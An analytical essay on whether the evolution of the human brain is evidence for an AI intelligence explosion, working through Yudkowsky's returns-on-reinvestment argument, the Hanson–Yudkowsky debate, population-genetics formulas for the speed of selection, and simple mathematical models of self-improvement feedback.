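# Natural selection does not improve itself: what human evolution can and cannot show about an intelligence explosion

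## The argument from human evolution and the objection to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines take over the work of improving machine intelligence, each improvement makes them better at that work, and their ability climbs far beyond the human level. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) pointed out that people could set a good enough machine to "designing an even better machine", and expected an "explosion" to follow. Good gave the argument its usual form in a 1965 paper, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it the last invention that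 people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Some later quotations drop this condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* keeps it.

Good's reasoning leaves out how much better each new design would be. A better designer produces a better design, but it may be only slightly better. If a gain of one unit made possible a further gain of half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, the total gain would never exceed two units. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) called the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the ability gained when a mind works on making minds larger, faster or better designed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same phrase in discussing whether an explosion is plausible.

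Yudkowsky sorted the possible answers using a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above one and shrinks with each round if k is below one. Enrico Fermi's first working pile, in Chicago in December 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons are released late. If k had been 1.0006 counting only "prompt" neutrons, which are released immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on how long each gain takes to produce the next, as well as on the size of the gain. Applied to intelligence, k gives three cases.

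- With k below one there is an "intelligence fizzle". Easy improvements run out, and each further step in performance costs exponentially more computation, so that an amount of work w returns only log(w). Reinvestment hardly helps. For w = 1,000 the return is 6.908; add that to the original work and the return is 6.915; another round changes nothing in the third decimal place.
- With k slightly above one, AI behaves like the world economy, in which people have long reinvested their discoveries and got roughly exponential growth. Machines join as extra workers and the growth rate rises gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.
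- With k far above one, and prompt returns, there is an explosion in the full sense. An AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more hardware, and is soon better placed to do so again. Yudkowsky's own expectations lie here.

Recent models express the question in terms of an exponent. In the common form, which Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, ability rises at a rate proportional to its own level raised to a power r. Ability grows more slowly than exponentially when r is below one, exponentially when r equals one, and towards infinity at a finite date when r is above one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion likewise occurs only when the measure of returns exceeds one. The scale for r differs from the scale for k, because a pile with any constant k above one and a constant delay grows exponentially, which corresponds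 to r = 1.

### The hominid record as evidence

Nobody in 2013 could measure k for a machine that improves itself, so people argued from indirect evidence. Some of it supports the view that self-improvement would fizzle. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the evolution of the human brain.

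In this debate, "hominid" means any member of the human line since its split from the chimpanzee line, though biologists now say "hominin".

| | Earliest fossils | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | about 4.2 million years ago | about 400–500 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | about 1.8 million years ago | about 600–1,200 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago | about 1,250–1,400 cm³ |

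The volumes are rough, since individuals varied widely and *Homo erectus* brains grew over the species' long history. Behaviour changed along with brain size. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) links the arrival of *Homo erectus* to a dramatic enlargement of the skull and to the appearance, at about the same time, of handaxes for particular tasks and signs of coordinated long-distance hunting.

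Yudkowsky uses intervals of 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. His first interval starts before the oldest *Australopithecus* fossils, and his second ends at the present. On the dates in the table, the intervals are about 2.4 and 1.5 million years, but the choice of dates makes little difference to the argument. If each comparable step in intelligence had required ten times the effort of the one before, and effort had accumulated at a steady rate, the later interval should have lasted 24 or 32 million years, yet it was shorter than the earlier one.

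Laid out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection worked on the hominid line with roughly constant power.
2. Later gains in intelligence did not take exponentially more time than earlier ones.
3. So better brains did not become steeply harder to find as brains improved, at least up to the human level.
4. So a mind that does its own improving should speed up, because every gain strengthens the improver and the problem does not get harder fast enough to cancel the advantage.

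In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that selection had exerted "roughly constant optimization power on the hominid line". By 2013 he argued that only the procedure had stayed the same, with no innovation on the scale of sexual reproduction during the period. The pressure on brains had probably risen, because competition among hominids increasingly depended on who had the better brain. Rising pressure weakens the inference. If more design effort (the searching, testing and selecting that improves a design, which Yudkowsky calls optimization pressure) went into each million years, steady progress per million years could hide falling returns per unit of effort. Yudkowsky thinks population genetics leaves little room for this.

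The claim about time has its own weakness, because the names given to fossils do not mark equal steps in intelligence. Yudkowsky raises this himself and calls the short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Extending the argument to self-improving minds also requires an assumption that the numbered list leaves out, that a problem which did not get steeply harder for natural selection will not get steeply harder for a human or machine engineer either.

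### Where the loop is missing

A careless version of the argument skips most of these steps. It concludes that the human line is an early intelligence explosion from two claims: that hominids became intelligent, and that intelligence produces more intelligence. The objection is that the second claim is false of genetic evolution, because natural selection did not improve as hominids got smarter.

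Yudkowsky set out the distinction behind this objection before almost anyone raised it against him. His blog essay *Optimization and the Singularity* appeared on 23 June 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted it as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. The essay separates an object level, the designs being improved (such as cats, butterflies and brains), from a meta level, the process that improves them (mutation, recombination and selection). This process is far simpler than a cat. Selection produces genes, but in general they "do not turn around and optimize natural selection". Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions. Cells, DNA and sexual recombination are products of evolution that changed how evolution works, and biologists divide the history of life by them, but they all arose long before the hominids.

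For everything else, the essay compares selection to a "protected interpreter". In computing, an interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of other programs. A programmer can keep rewriting those programs without changing the interpreter.

A mutation that made some *Homo erectus* better at planning a hunt may have helped its bearer leave more children, and so may have spread. The next useful mutation still arose from copying error, without foresight, and spread only through differences in survival and reproduction. The planner's skill did not help design the next brain. In this respect, natural selection was a fixed optimizer, meaning an improving process whose power does not depend on the ability of what it produces. A reinvestment loop would require the ability gained to raise the rate or quality of further design effort.

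Evolution can speed up without such a loop. A new adaptation often makes others possible, and Yudkowsky grants that gene pools build on their own complexity in this way. He compares evolution to a jumper leaping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". An accelerating increase in brain size would therefore not be evidence that intelligence had begun to improve itself, nor would a steady increase be evidence that it cannot.

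The essay treats human technology the same way. Science builds on science, but the brain that does the work has the same basic parts as the brains of the first farmers, and nobody has yet rewritten it. An AI able to redesign itself down to its machine code would differ from both cases because everything that did the designing would be open to redesign. The machine code and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but neither does any designing.

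Readers immediately disputed the separation. One commenter on *Optimization and the Singularity* replied that a creature's whole ecosystem and surroundings select it, and that these can hardly be simpler than the creature. This is a fair correction to the claim about simplicity, but it does less damage to the claim about loops, because a richer environment changes which variants succeed without directing mutation toward them. Another commenter argued that intelligent animals had guided evolution for millions of years by choosing their mates. If the effect was large, the hominid record would contain some feedback after all.

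### What a sceptic and Yudkowsky can each conclude

A sceptic can argue that human evolution is not a precedent for an intelligence explosion, because natural selection does not improve itself. The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) makes a similar argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, against the related fear that AI capabilities will leap suddenly, as human capabilities did. The animals in each generation perform many billions of steps of learning over their lives, but what they learned is lost when they die. Differences in how many offspring they leave then shift the population's traits slightly. Pope concludes that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution, which do not apply to AI training.

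The objection also weakens a comparison in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which maps ways for AI to improve itself onto the evolution of human intelligence. Under the heading "Genetic RSI" (for recursive self-improvement), the paper pairs an AI's work on its own code with genetic evolution. The AI case is recursive because the AI edits its own code. Genes are something like code for building a brain, but no hominid ever edited them.

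The sceptic can therefore say that human evolution gives us no example of self-improvement running its course, and that its pace, fast or slow, does not measure how quickly a self-improving machine would progress. It does not follow that no explosion will happen. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* mocks that inference with an imaginary observer at the dawn of the hominids, who notes that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without transforming the planet and sees no reason for that to change. Still, without a precedent, those who expect an explosion need evidence from elsewhere, and this is where the sceptical case is strongest. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, contends that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported.

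Yudkowsky agrees that the hominid record contains no feedback loop, and his argument depends on this. While the improving process stays the same, one can plot cumulative design effort against the ability it has produced. From this plot, called the returns curve, one can learn something about the difficulty of the problem without the effects of feedback. Yudkowsky then asks what happens if the mind being improved supplies the effort, a step he calls folding the curve in on itself. He expects such a mind either to stall, because it is too weak to make improvements that matter, or to get past that point and improve at an accelerating rate.

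The 2013 paper uses the hominid record as its opening argument that k is far above one, but the record supports less than that placement might suggest. The value of k depends on both the returns curve and what one can call the feedback curve, which links the ability reached to the rate at which new design effort arrives. If selection was a fixed optimizer, hominid ability added nothing to the supply of design effort, so the feedback curve was flat and k cannot be estimated from the record. The record can still remove one reason for expecting k to be below one, the claim that every further step in intelligence requires exponentially more design effort than the last.

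Even that result covers only the range from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky says that nobody has a reason to expect the difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level. This is plausible as a claim about smooth curves, but it does not rest on fossil evidence. We also can't use the curve to determine how capable an AI must be before it stops stalling. In 2008 he described the whole exercise as reasoning by analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions.

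Yudkowsky also insisted that the usual graph of ability against time is the wrong one, and that the horizontal axis should show optimization power. Researchers can date fossils and measure skull volumes, but they can't measure optimization power from fossils. Anyone who wants to draw Yudkowsky's graph therefore has to work out from the theory of natural selection how much selection can improve a species in a million years.

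## What sets the speed of natural selection

Natural selection improves a species by repeating a cycle. Copying errors produce new gene variants, recombination mixes two parents' variants in each child, and differences in survival and reproduction make some variants more common. Only a few quantities determine the speed of this cycle. If the organisms' intelligence were one of them, smarter hominids would have sped up their own evolution, and the hominid record would contain a reinvestment loop.

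At a typical error rate, a given letter of DNA mutates about once in a hundred million copyings. The enzymes that copy and repair DNA set this rate, and an animal with a good memory has much the same enzymes as one with a poor memory. The errors are also no more likely to occur where they would help. Similarly, when recombination shuffles a parent's genes, which of the two copies of a gene ends up in a particular egg or sperm generally doesn't depend on which copy is better.

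Intelligence matters to natural selection, or brains would never have grown. But it matters as a trait under selection, like running speed or resistance to malaria. A standard formula from animal breeding shows that the speed of change in such a trait depends on how much individuals differ in it, not on the level they have all reached.

### One generation of selection

The breeder's equation is:

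R = h² × S

Here S, the selection differential, is how far the parents' average for a trait exceeds the population's average, counting each parent once per surviving child. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in that trait that children reliably inherit. The response, R, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

In a hypothetical population, brains average 800 cm³. The parents, weighted by their number of surviving children, average 804 cm³, so the selection differential, S, is 4 cm³. With a heritability of one half, the next generation averages 802 cm³. If every individual had 200 cm³ more brain and the differences between them stayed the same, the parents would average 1,004 cm³ in a population that averaged 1,000 cm³. The next generation would again gain 2 cm³, so the bigger-brained population would evolve no faster.

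Brains would evolve faster only with more heritable variation or stronger selection, which means that differences in brains would have a larger effect on the number of surviving offspring. Rising intelligence might indirectly cause either change through mate choice, learning or population growth, but each of these routes needs its own evidence because the equation doesn't guarantee that rising intelligence has this effect.

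The breeder's equation predicts change over only one generation. Selection uses up the variation it works on, because the best variants spread to the whole population, and in the long run mutation has to supply more. Over thousands of generations, the speed depends on how often useful mutations appear and what happens to them.

### The fate of one mutation

Suppose that carriers of a new mutation leave 1 + s times as many surviving children as everyone else, so that s = 0.03 means a 3% advantage. Most such mutations disappear anyway. There is only one carrier at first, who may die young or happen to pass on the other copy of the gene. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses the standard estimate of the chance of fixation, the spread of a variant until the whole population carries it:

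chance of fixation ≈ 2s

The estimate comes from a 1927 paper by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Let p be the chance that a single copy founds a line that lasts. The copy leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, 1 + s on average, and its line dies out only if all of their lines do. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption, then 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). When s and p are small, expanding the right-hand side and dropping the smallest terms leaves sp = p²/2, so p = 2s. Population size does not affect the result, because nearly all the risk of dying out has passed once a few hundred copies exist.

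A mutation that gets through this lottery then spreads steadily. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s. The ratio has to climb from about 1/N to about N, where N is the size of the population. That is a factor of N², and it takes this long:

generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

Yudkowsky's example is a mutation with a 3% advantage, which *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* calls "pretty darned large, as mutations go". In a population of 500,000, it has a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population (5.8% by the unsimplified equation). This takes about 875 generations, or nearly 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Population size makes little difference to the time, since the same mutation would take 768 generations in a population of 100,000. The size of the advantage matters far more. A mutation with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations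 in a population of a million.

Both formulas are approximations. A commenter on the essay pointed out that 2s holds for a population of constant size and for a dominant mutation, one that has its full effect even when inherited from only one parent. The chance is higher in a growing population and lower in a shrinking one. Also, s measures an advantage in number of offspring, and a small edge in ability can produce a large s. Another commenter gave the example of a runner who is 1% faster than everyone else and so wins every race.

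A particular mutation can take longer to appear and take hold than to spread. With one error per hundred million copies, a population of a million produces a given mutation about once in a hundred generations. If the mutation has a 6% chance of taking hold each time it appears, it will need about 17 appearances on average, or about 1,700 generations. It then takes about 920 more generations to spread through the population.

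### From single mutations to a rate of improvement

These results combine into a rate. Let U be the number of beneficial mutations per individual per generation. A population of N individuals produces N × U of them each generation. A fraction 2s reaches fixation, and each one that does raises average fitness by s. So, while beneficial mutations are rare:

gain in fitness per generation ≈ N × U × 2s × s = 2NUs²

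Suppose that in a population of 10,000, each individual has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a new mutation that raises fitness by 1%. Such a mutation appears about once every hundred generations, and one in fifty of them spreads to the whole population. The population therefore gains 1% in fitness about every 5,000 generations, or 125,000 years at 25 years per generation. Doubling the population would double this rate. Doubling the advantage of each mutation would quadruple it, because mutations with a bigger advantage are more likely to spread and add more fitness when they do.

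Intelligence is not a term in this formula either. N multiplied by the overall mutation rate gives the number of new variants a population produces each generation, which is the closest thing here to a count of design effort. How many of those variants help, and by how much, depends on the problem being solved. A more intelligent species could still produce more variants by growing its population, but many successful species have large populations without being intelligent.

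The formula fails when beneficial mutations are common. In a large asexual population, several may spread at once in different lines, which compete until one displaces the others. Doubling the population then yields much less than double the speed. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008, without doing the calculation, that speed would rise with the logarithm of population size. His guess is roughly right for competing asexual lines, but when beneficial mutations are rare, speed is proportional to N.

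Selection can also act without new mutations if useful variants are already present. *Embracing Complexity*, a 2023 review of evolution experiments on yeast, reports that existing variants respond first and that adaptation does not come mainly from new mutations. Brain size probably responds similarly over short periods, since many genes affect it and people vary in them. The breeder's equation is therefore the better guide over a few dozen generations, while the mutation formula matters more over the roughly hundred thousand generations that separate us from *Australopithecus*.

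### Genes that need other genes

Some mutations are useful only in combination with others. Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage to animals that also carry variant A, and does nothing for the rest. While only 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once every animal carries A, the chance is 10%. So B has almost no chance of fixation until A has spread, and a variant C that depends on both has almost none until B has spread too. Later, a new version of A may come to depend on B and C, after which losing any of the three stops the whole combination from working.

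The serial depth of a design is the number of steps that have to happen in order. A larger population can try more variants at the same time, and stronger selection shortens each step, but the steps still have to happen in order. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* estimates about a thousand generations for each step and several million years for a new complex adaptation.

That is somewhat pessimistic, because the steps can overlap. Yudkowsky granted this when readers questioned him, since there would be real pressure in favour of B once half the population had A. He did not know offhand how long it takes to reach half, but the argument from ratios gives ln(N)/s generations, exactly half the time to fixation. With 3% advantages in a population of 500,000, ten dependent steps would take roughly 4,800 generations with this overlap and 8,750 without it. Both figures exclude the wait for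 each mutation to appear.

The human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of smaller changes. Yudkowsky suspects that selection on hominid brains was intense, and he uses serial depth to explain why it didn't produce a largely new organ. Intense selection can spread many independent improvements at once, but a few hundred thousand generations are too few to build a long series of new parts that each depend on earlier ones.

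If intelligence did enter the cycle, it could save the most time by reducing serial depth. An engineer who can picture A, B and C together can build all three at once, even if none of them is useful alone.

### When evolution changed its own search

The cycle itself has changed over time. Early life lacked the kind of sex animals have, in which two parents contribute to every child. Without it, two useful mutations that arose in different individuals could come together only if one of them happened again in the other's descendants. With sex, a descendant of both individuals can inherit both mutations.

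One way to measure the difference is to count the bits of information a gene pool gains from selection in each generation, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If two parents have 16 children and only 2 survive, selection has kept one in eight, or three bits. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, another of Yudkowsky's 2007 essays, used similar reasoning to argue that a mammal's gene pool gains at most about one bit per generation. It also derived a cap on how much genetic information selection can maintain against mutation. An addendum reports that a simple simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match the result. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that a sexual population could maintain far more information than the essay allowed.

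MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* had already explained why sex makes such a difference. In his model, each of G genes is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. A population gains at most about half a bit per generation without recombination, but on the order of √G bits with it.

The breeder's equation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the number of genes, G, is a million, and half are good on average. By chance, individuals differ from the average by around 500 good genes, which is half the square root of a million. If only the better half of the population breeds, the parents average about 400 good genes above the mean, and in this simple model their children inherit the whole gain. Recombination then produces new combinations of genes, which restores a wide spread for selection to act on. Without recombination, the best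 genome in an asexual population takes over, the differences disappear, and further selection depends on new mutations.

Sex also raises the tolerable number of mutations per genome per generation from about one to about the square root of the genome's size. If m is the chance of an error at each position, the largest genome that selection can maintain grows from about 1/m to about 1/m², which agrees with Wei Dai's simulation. When m is one in a hundred million, the limit without sex is about a hundred million positions, far fewer than the roughly three billion in the human genome. The limit with sex is so high that it hardly restricts genome size.

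Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a much lower limit, which he first derived in 1995. It is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. The two limits differ so much partly because they apply to different things. MacKay's model covers a whole genome whose genes act independently, in a population where half of every generation fails to breed for genetic reasons. Worden's limit applies to the genetic information expressed in one part of the organism, and depends on the selection pressure on that part. Selection for brains in hominids was probably never as strong as selection for good genes in MacKay's model, so MacKay's figure is best read as a ceiling far above the actual rate. Neither limit depends on how intelligent the organisms are, which matters more for the question of feedback.

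In one experiment, sex sped up adaptation in baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without it. Biologists had six populations mate every 90 generations and kept twelve others asexual, with roughly 100,000 cells in each. After about 1,000 generations, the sexual populations had gained significantly more fitness. The biologists also sequenced some of the populations every 90 generations to follow individual mutations. In the asexual populations, mutations in the same line rose and fell in frequency together. Harmful ones reached fixation alongside useful ones, and some useful ones died out because a competing line was fitter. In the sexual populations, most mutations rose or fell independently, fewer reached fixation, and the biologists identified no harmful ones among those that did.

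But sexual reproduction evolved about a billion years before the first hominid, so it can't explain a change in pace within hominid history.

### Mutation rates and evolvability

Mutation rates can evolve too. A bacterium with a broken DNA-repair gene produces more mutations. Most are neutral or harmful, but its descendants are also more likely to acquire one that helps in a new environment. When that mutation spreads, the broken gene spreads with it. Akst describes a related result in *Evolvability, observed*, from a long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* in which the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential to adapt.

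Evolvability is the capacity to produce useful heritable variation. A faster mutation rate is a crude form of it. Whether selection can steer mutations towards the useful ones is harder to answer. Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence on whether selection shapes evolvability.

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in unshaken glass vials. A type that produces cellulose does well there by forming a mat at the surface. Once the mat exists, mutants that produce no cellulose do better. They set up four populations of eight lines each and required every line to switch back and forth between the two types by mutation. When a line failed to produce the required type in time, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line.

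One population died out after 48 switches. In two others, the winning lines had lost a DNA-repair gene, and their mutation rates had risen 300-fold and 350-fold across the genome. The fourth lasted for 80 switches, and its overall mutation rate never changed. Its lines at first switched through mutations scattered over many genes. Later they switched mainly through mutations in a single regulatory gene, and within it mainly at a sequence of seven DNA letters that cells easily duplicate or drop by mistake. An extra copy of the sequence disables the gene and turns cellulose production on, and losing that copy turns it off again. The mutation rate at this spot rose about 10,000-fold. After the lines began to switch this way, the share that died out at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

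This is an exception to the rule that mutations fall without regard to need, but it required no foresight. The bias was towards changes that had helped the bacteria's ancestors, and it was useful only because the same two challenges kept coming back. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and think such strict selection among lines is probably limited in nature. Their best candidates for a similar bias in nature are disease-causing microbes, which face recurring attacks from immune systems and carry similar mutation-prone sequences. Hominids are poor candidates because they lived in few populations, took decades to produce a generation, and are not known to have faced a challenge that repeatedly reversed in this way. Even if they did evolve something similar, it would have been a change in how their cells copy DNA and would not have required intelligence.

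### Why such changes are rare

Making evolution faster does not by itself cause a genetic change to spread. The benefit may come a thousand generations later, and if the change leaves its carriers with fewer offspring now, it will disappear long before then. By Yudkowsky's rough estimate, such a change must also help its carriers survive or reproduce within two generations.

Sex speeds up evolution, but that does not explain how it arose. A mother passes on all her genes if she reproduces alone and only half if she mates. Otto and Lenormand (2002) report that genome mixing is risky in theoretical models and that the conditions favouring high rates of it are often quite restrictive. They suspect this is partly because many of the models assume infinite, unstructured populations isolated from other species.

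Several readers of Yudkowsky's essays thought that he separated short-term from long-term benefits too sharply, because a long-term benefit can begin as a short-term one. Parasites adapt to the gene combinations that are common among the parents, so a child with a new combination may be healthier straight away. If this is why sex persists, then sex speeds up evolution and also brings a benefit soon enough for selection to favor it. Something similar happened in the vials. Each mutation that helped make the fast-mutating sequence possible spread because it produced the type that was doing well at the time. Easier switching was a by-product, which competition between lines then preserved. Both cases fit the rule that a trait must bring a short-term benefit, but they show that the rule allows more traits with long-term benefits than it first seems to.

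Yudkowsky also uses the rule to argue that the rarity of such changes is not a sign that they are hard to make or not worth having. He thought that any creative biologist could come up with five good ones in five minutes, and that evolution does not produce them because selection cannot favor a change for its future benefits. This is plausible, but ideas are easy to list, and nobody has shown that those five would work.

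### Hanson's test against the history of life

If changes to the search are rare and powerful, one might expect them to stand out in the history of life. Hanson tried to check this in June 2008 in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. He read Yudkowsky's essay on optimization as ranking what drives growth. On this reading, the growth rate should jump most when a new kind of optimizer arrives, such as natural selection or brains with culture, less with meta-level changes such as cells, sex, writing and science, and least with object-level inventions.

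Hanson then took five dramatic events from the fossil record. The table sets them beside the reading that Yudkowsky later gave of each.

| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Opened up many new designs; whether the search changed is a matter of taste |
| Filamentous prokaryotes (simple cells in chains) | 3.5 | Nothing of note |
| Single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 | Nothing of note |
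| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | The standard example of a change to the search |
| Metazoans (many-celled animals) | 0.6 | Opened up many new designs; the search stayed much the same |

Hanson counted perhaps two of the five as meta-level changes and none as a new optimizer. He admitted that the fossil record is too poor for a strong test. He had more confidence in the record of the human economy, where he saw three great accelerations: the first humans, farming and industry. These were similar in size, but on his reading of Yudkowsky the first should have been much larger than the others. The causes did not fit Yudkowsky's account either. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry had to wait for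 networks of specialists, which only a large enough economy could support.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to derive such predictions, and that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy a day but hunts 20% better, it replaces the old kind. With the same number of rabbits to eat, there may then be fewer wolves, even though selection has improved their design. Yudkowsky would rather measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. This is close to the fixation time, but fossils rarely show it.

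He also denied believing that the more meta a change is, the greater its effect. Object-level inventions can have enormous effects. Many-celled bodies, for example, made a vast range of new designs possible without altering mutation, recombination or selection. Such inventions account for most of the evolutionary record because changes to the search are so rare. In his view, little happened at the meta level between the first sexually reproducing animals and the arrival of humans. He claimed that recursion in AI would add something new.

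The classification is also less firm than either of them needed. Yudkowsky dismissed the first eukaryotes, but a reader objected that their mitochondria, which power the cell, supplied enough energy for far larger genomes and so may have increased both the speed of evolution and the range of designs it could reach. Yudkowsky could not decide how to classify cells. He noted that DNA opened up new designs and also copied information more accurately, and joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. There are only five events, so moving one or two of them between categories changes the result.

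Hanson was willing to agree that meta-level changes have more effect on average, provided Yudkowsky accepted that much else matters too. He still asked what data supported the abstractions if the historical record did not. Yudkowsky replied that the data needed depended on how precise a prediction one wanted, and that he wanted only coarse ones. This is a fair defence against Hanson's test, but it also means that the fossil record cannot count in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Experiments like the one with yeast, where researchers altered the search and left almost everything else alone, are better evidence that changing the search can matter.

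Hanson's last point is that an AI able to change its own meta level may not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". This point does not depend on how anyone classifies the fossils. Natural selection can't show whether an AI would have that wisdom, because it altered its own search only by accident.

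## One returns curve, with and without a loop

If natural selection and a self-improving machine faced the same problem, so that a given amount of design effort produced the same amount of ability in both, they could still progress at very different speeds. Selection would keep supplying effort at the same rate, while the machine would supply more as it improved. The size of the difference depends on two curves.

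Let C be cumulative design effort and I the ability it has produced. The returns curve links them:

I = F(C)

Under a fixed optimizer, effort accumulates at a constant rate p:

dC/dt = p

After a time t, ability is F(C₀ + pt), where C₀ is the effort already spent at the start. A plot of ability against time then has the same shape as the returns curve, only stretched or squeezed sideways. In a reinvestment loop, the rate depends on the ability reached, through the feedback curve G:

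dC/dt = G(I) = G(F(C))

Folding in means replacing the constant p with G(I) and keeping F unchanged. In Yudkowsky's version, a mind's current optimization power sets how fast it moves along the returns curve, which amounts to choosing G(I) = I.

### Three kinds of growth

The easiest curves to work with are powers, F(C) = C^a and G(I) = I^b. With a = 1, doubling the effort doubles the ability, which is what people mean by linear returns. With a = 0.5, doubling the ability takes four times the effort. The other exponent, b, is the strength of the feedback: doubling the ability multiplies the supply of new effort by 2^b. A fixed optimizer is the case b = 0. Putting the two curves together gives:

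dC/dt = C^(ab)

If C = 1 at the start, the solution is:

C = (1 + (1 − ab)t)^(1/(1 − ab)) when ab is not 1

C = e^t when ab = 1

When ab is below 1, effort and ability grow as powers of time, so they rise without limit but by a smaller percentage each year. When ab equals 1, they grow exponentially. When ab is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/(ab − 1), and C goes to infinity at that moment.

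The table shows ability for a = 1, with p = 1 for the fixed optimizer.

| Time | Fixed optimizer | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 11 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

Every column starts with the same ability and the same supply of effort. At time 0.5, the strongest loop is halfway to its blow-up and has reached 2, while the fixed optimizer has reached 1.5. Noise in the data could easily hide that gap.

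Ord's exponent r, which relates ability to its own rate of growth, equals 1 + b − 1/a in this model, so r exceeds 1 exactly when ab exceeds 1.

Ord shows that a blow-up requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes the same time, no feedback, however strong, can produce one. If b = 2 again but the machine collects its gains only once per unit of time, C goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million in the fifth round. This is still far faster than exponential growth. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, so in practice "blow-up" means growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking until a minimum round time or a ceiling on ability prevents it from shrinking further.

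Yudkowsky's own illustration uses Moore's law. Computing speed doubled about every eighteen months while human researchers thought at a constant speed. If the researchers were programs running on the latest chips, the first doubling would take eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. This assumes that the researchers speed up only when a doubling is complete. If they sped up continuously, computing speed would become infinite after 26 months. The illustration also assumes that factories and experiments speed up along with the researchers, and Yudkowsky does not offer it as a forecast.

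Chip makers' research spending grew exponentially rather than staying constant, which makes the returns curve a power law. By Yudkowsky's account, computing power doubled faster than the spending did, so a is above 1. Ability here is the researchers' own speed, so b is 1, and the curve still blows up once the loop is folded in.

### Diminishing returns inside a loop

Ability can grow fast despite diminishing returns. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, each doubling of ability requires four times the cumulative effort but also quadruples the supply of effort, so every doubling takes equally long. Effort grows as e^t and ability as e^(t/2). By time 10, ability has reached 148, compared with 3.3 for a fixed optimizer on the same returns curve and 36 for linear returns with b = 0.5.

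Returns can diminish much faster than a square root implies. If I = ln C, each extra unit of ability requires multiplying total effort by about 2.7. A fixed optimizer reaches an ability of 2.4 by time 10 and would not reach 10 until about time 22,000. If ability feeds back as G(I) = e^I, total effort grows as e^t and ability equals t, so ability rises at a constant rate and reaches 10 at time 10.

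The same logarithmic returns produce different results with other feedback curves. If G(I) = e^(2I), ability goes to infinity at time 1. If G(I) is any fixed power of I, effort accumulates only slightly faster than at a constant rate, and in the long run ability grows roughly as the logarithm of time.

If selection was a fixed optimizer, b was zero throughout the hominid record, so the record is evidence about a at most. The b that matters for an intelligence explosion is the one for AI research, which researchers have only recently begun to estimate. Linear returns in the fossil record therefore would not show that an explosion will happen, because with a = 1 the future could follow any column of the table, and diminishing returns would not rule one out.

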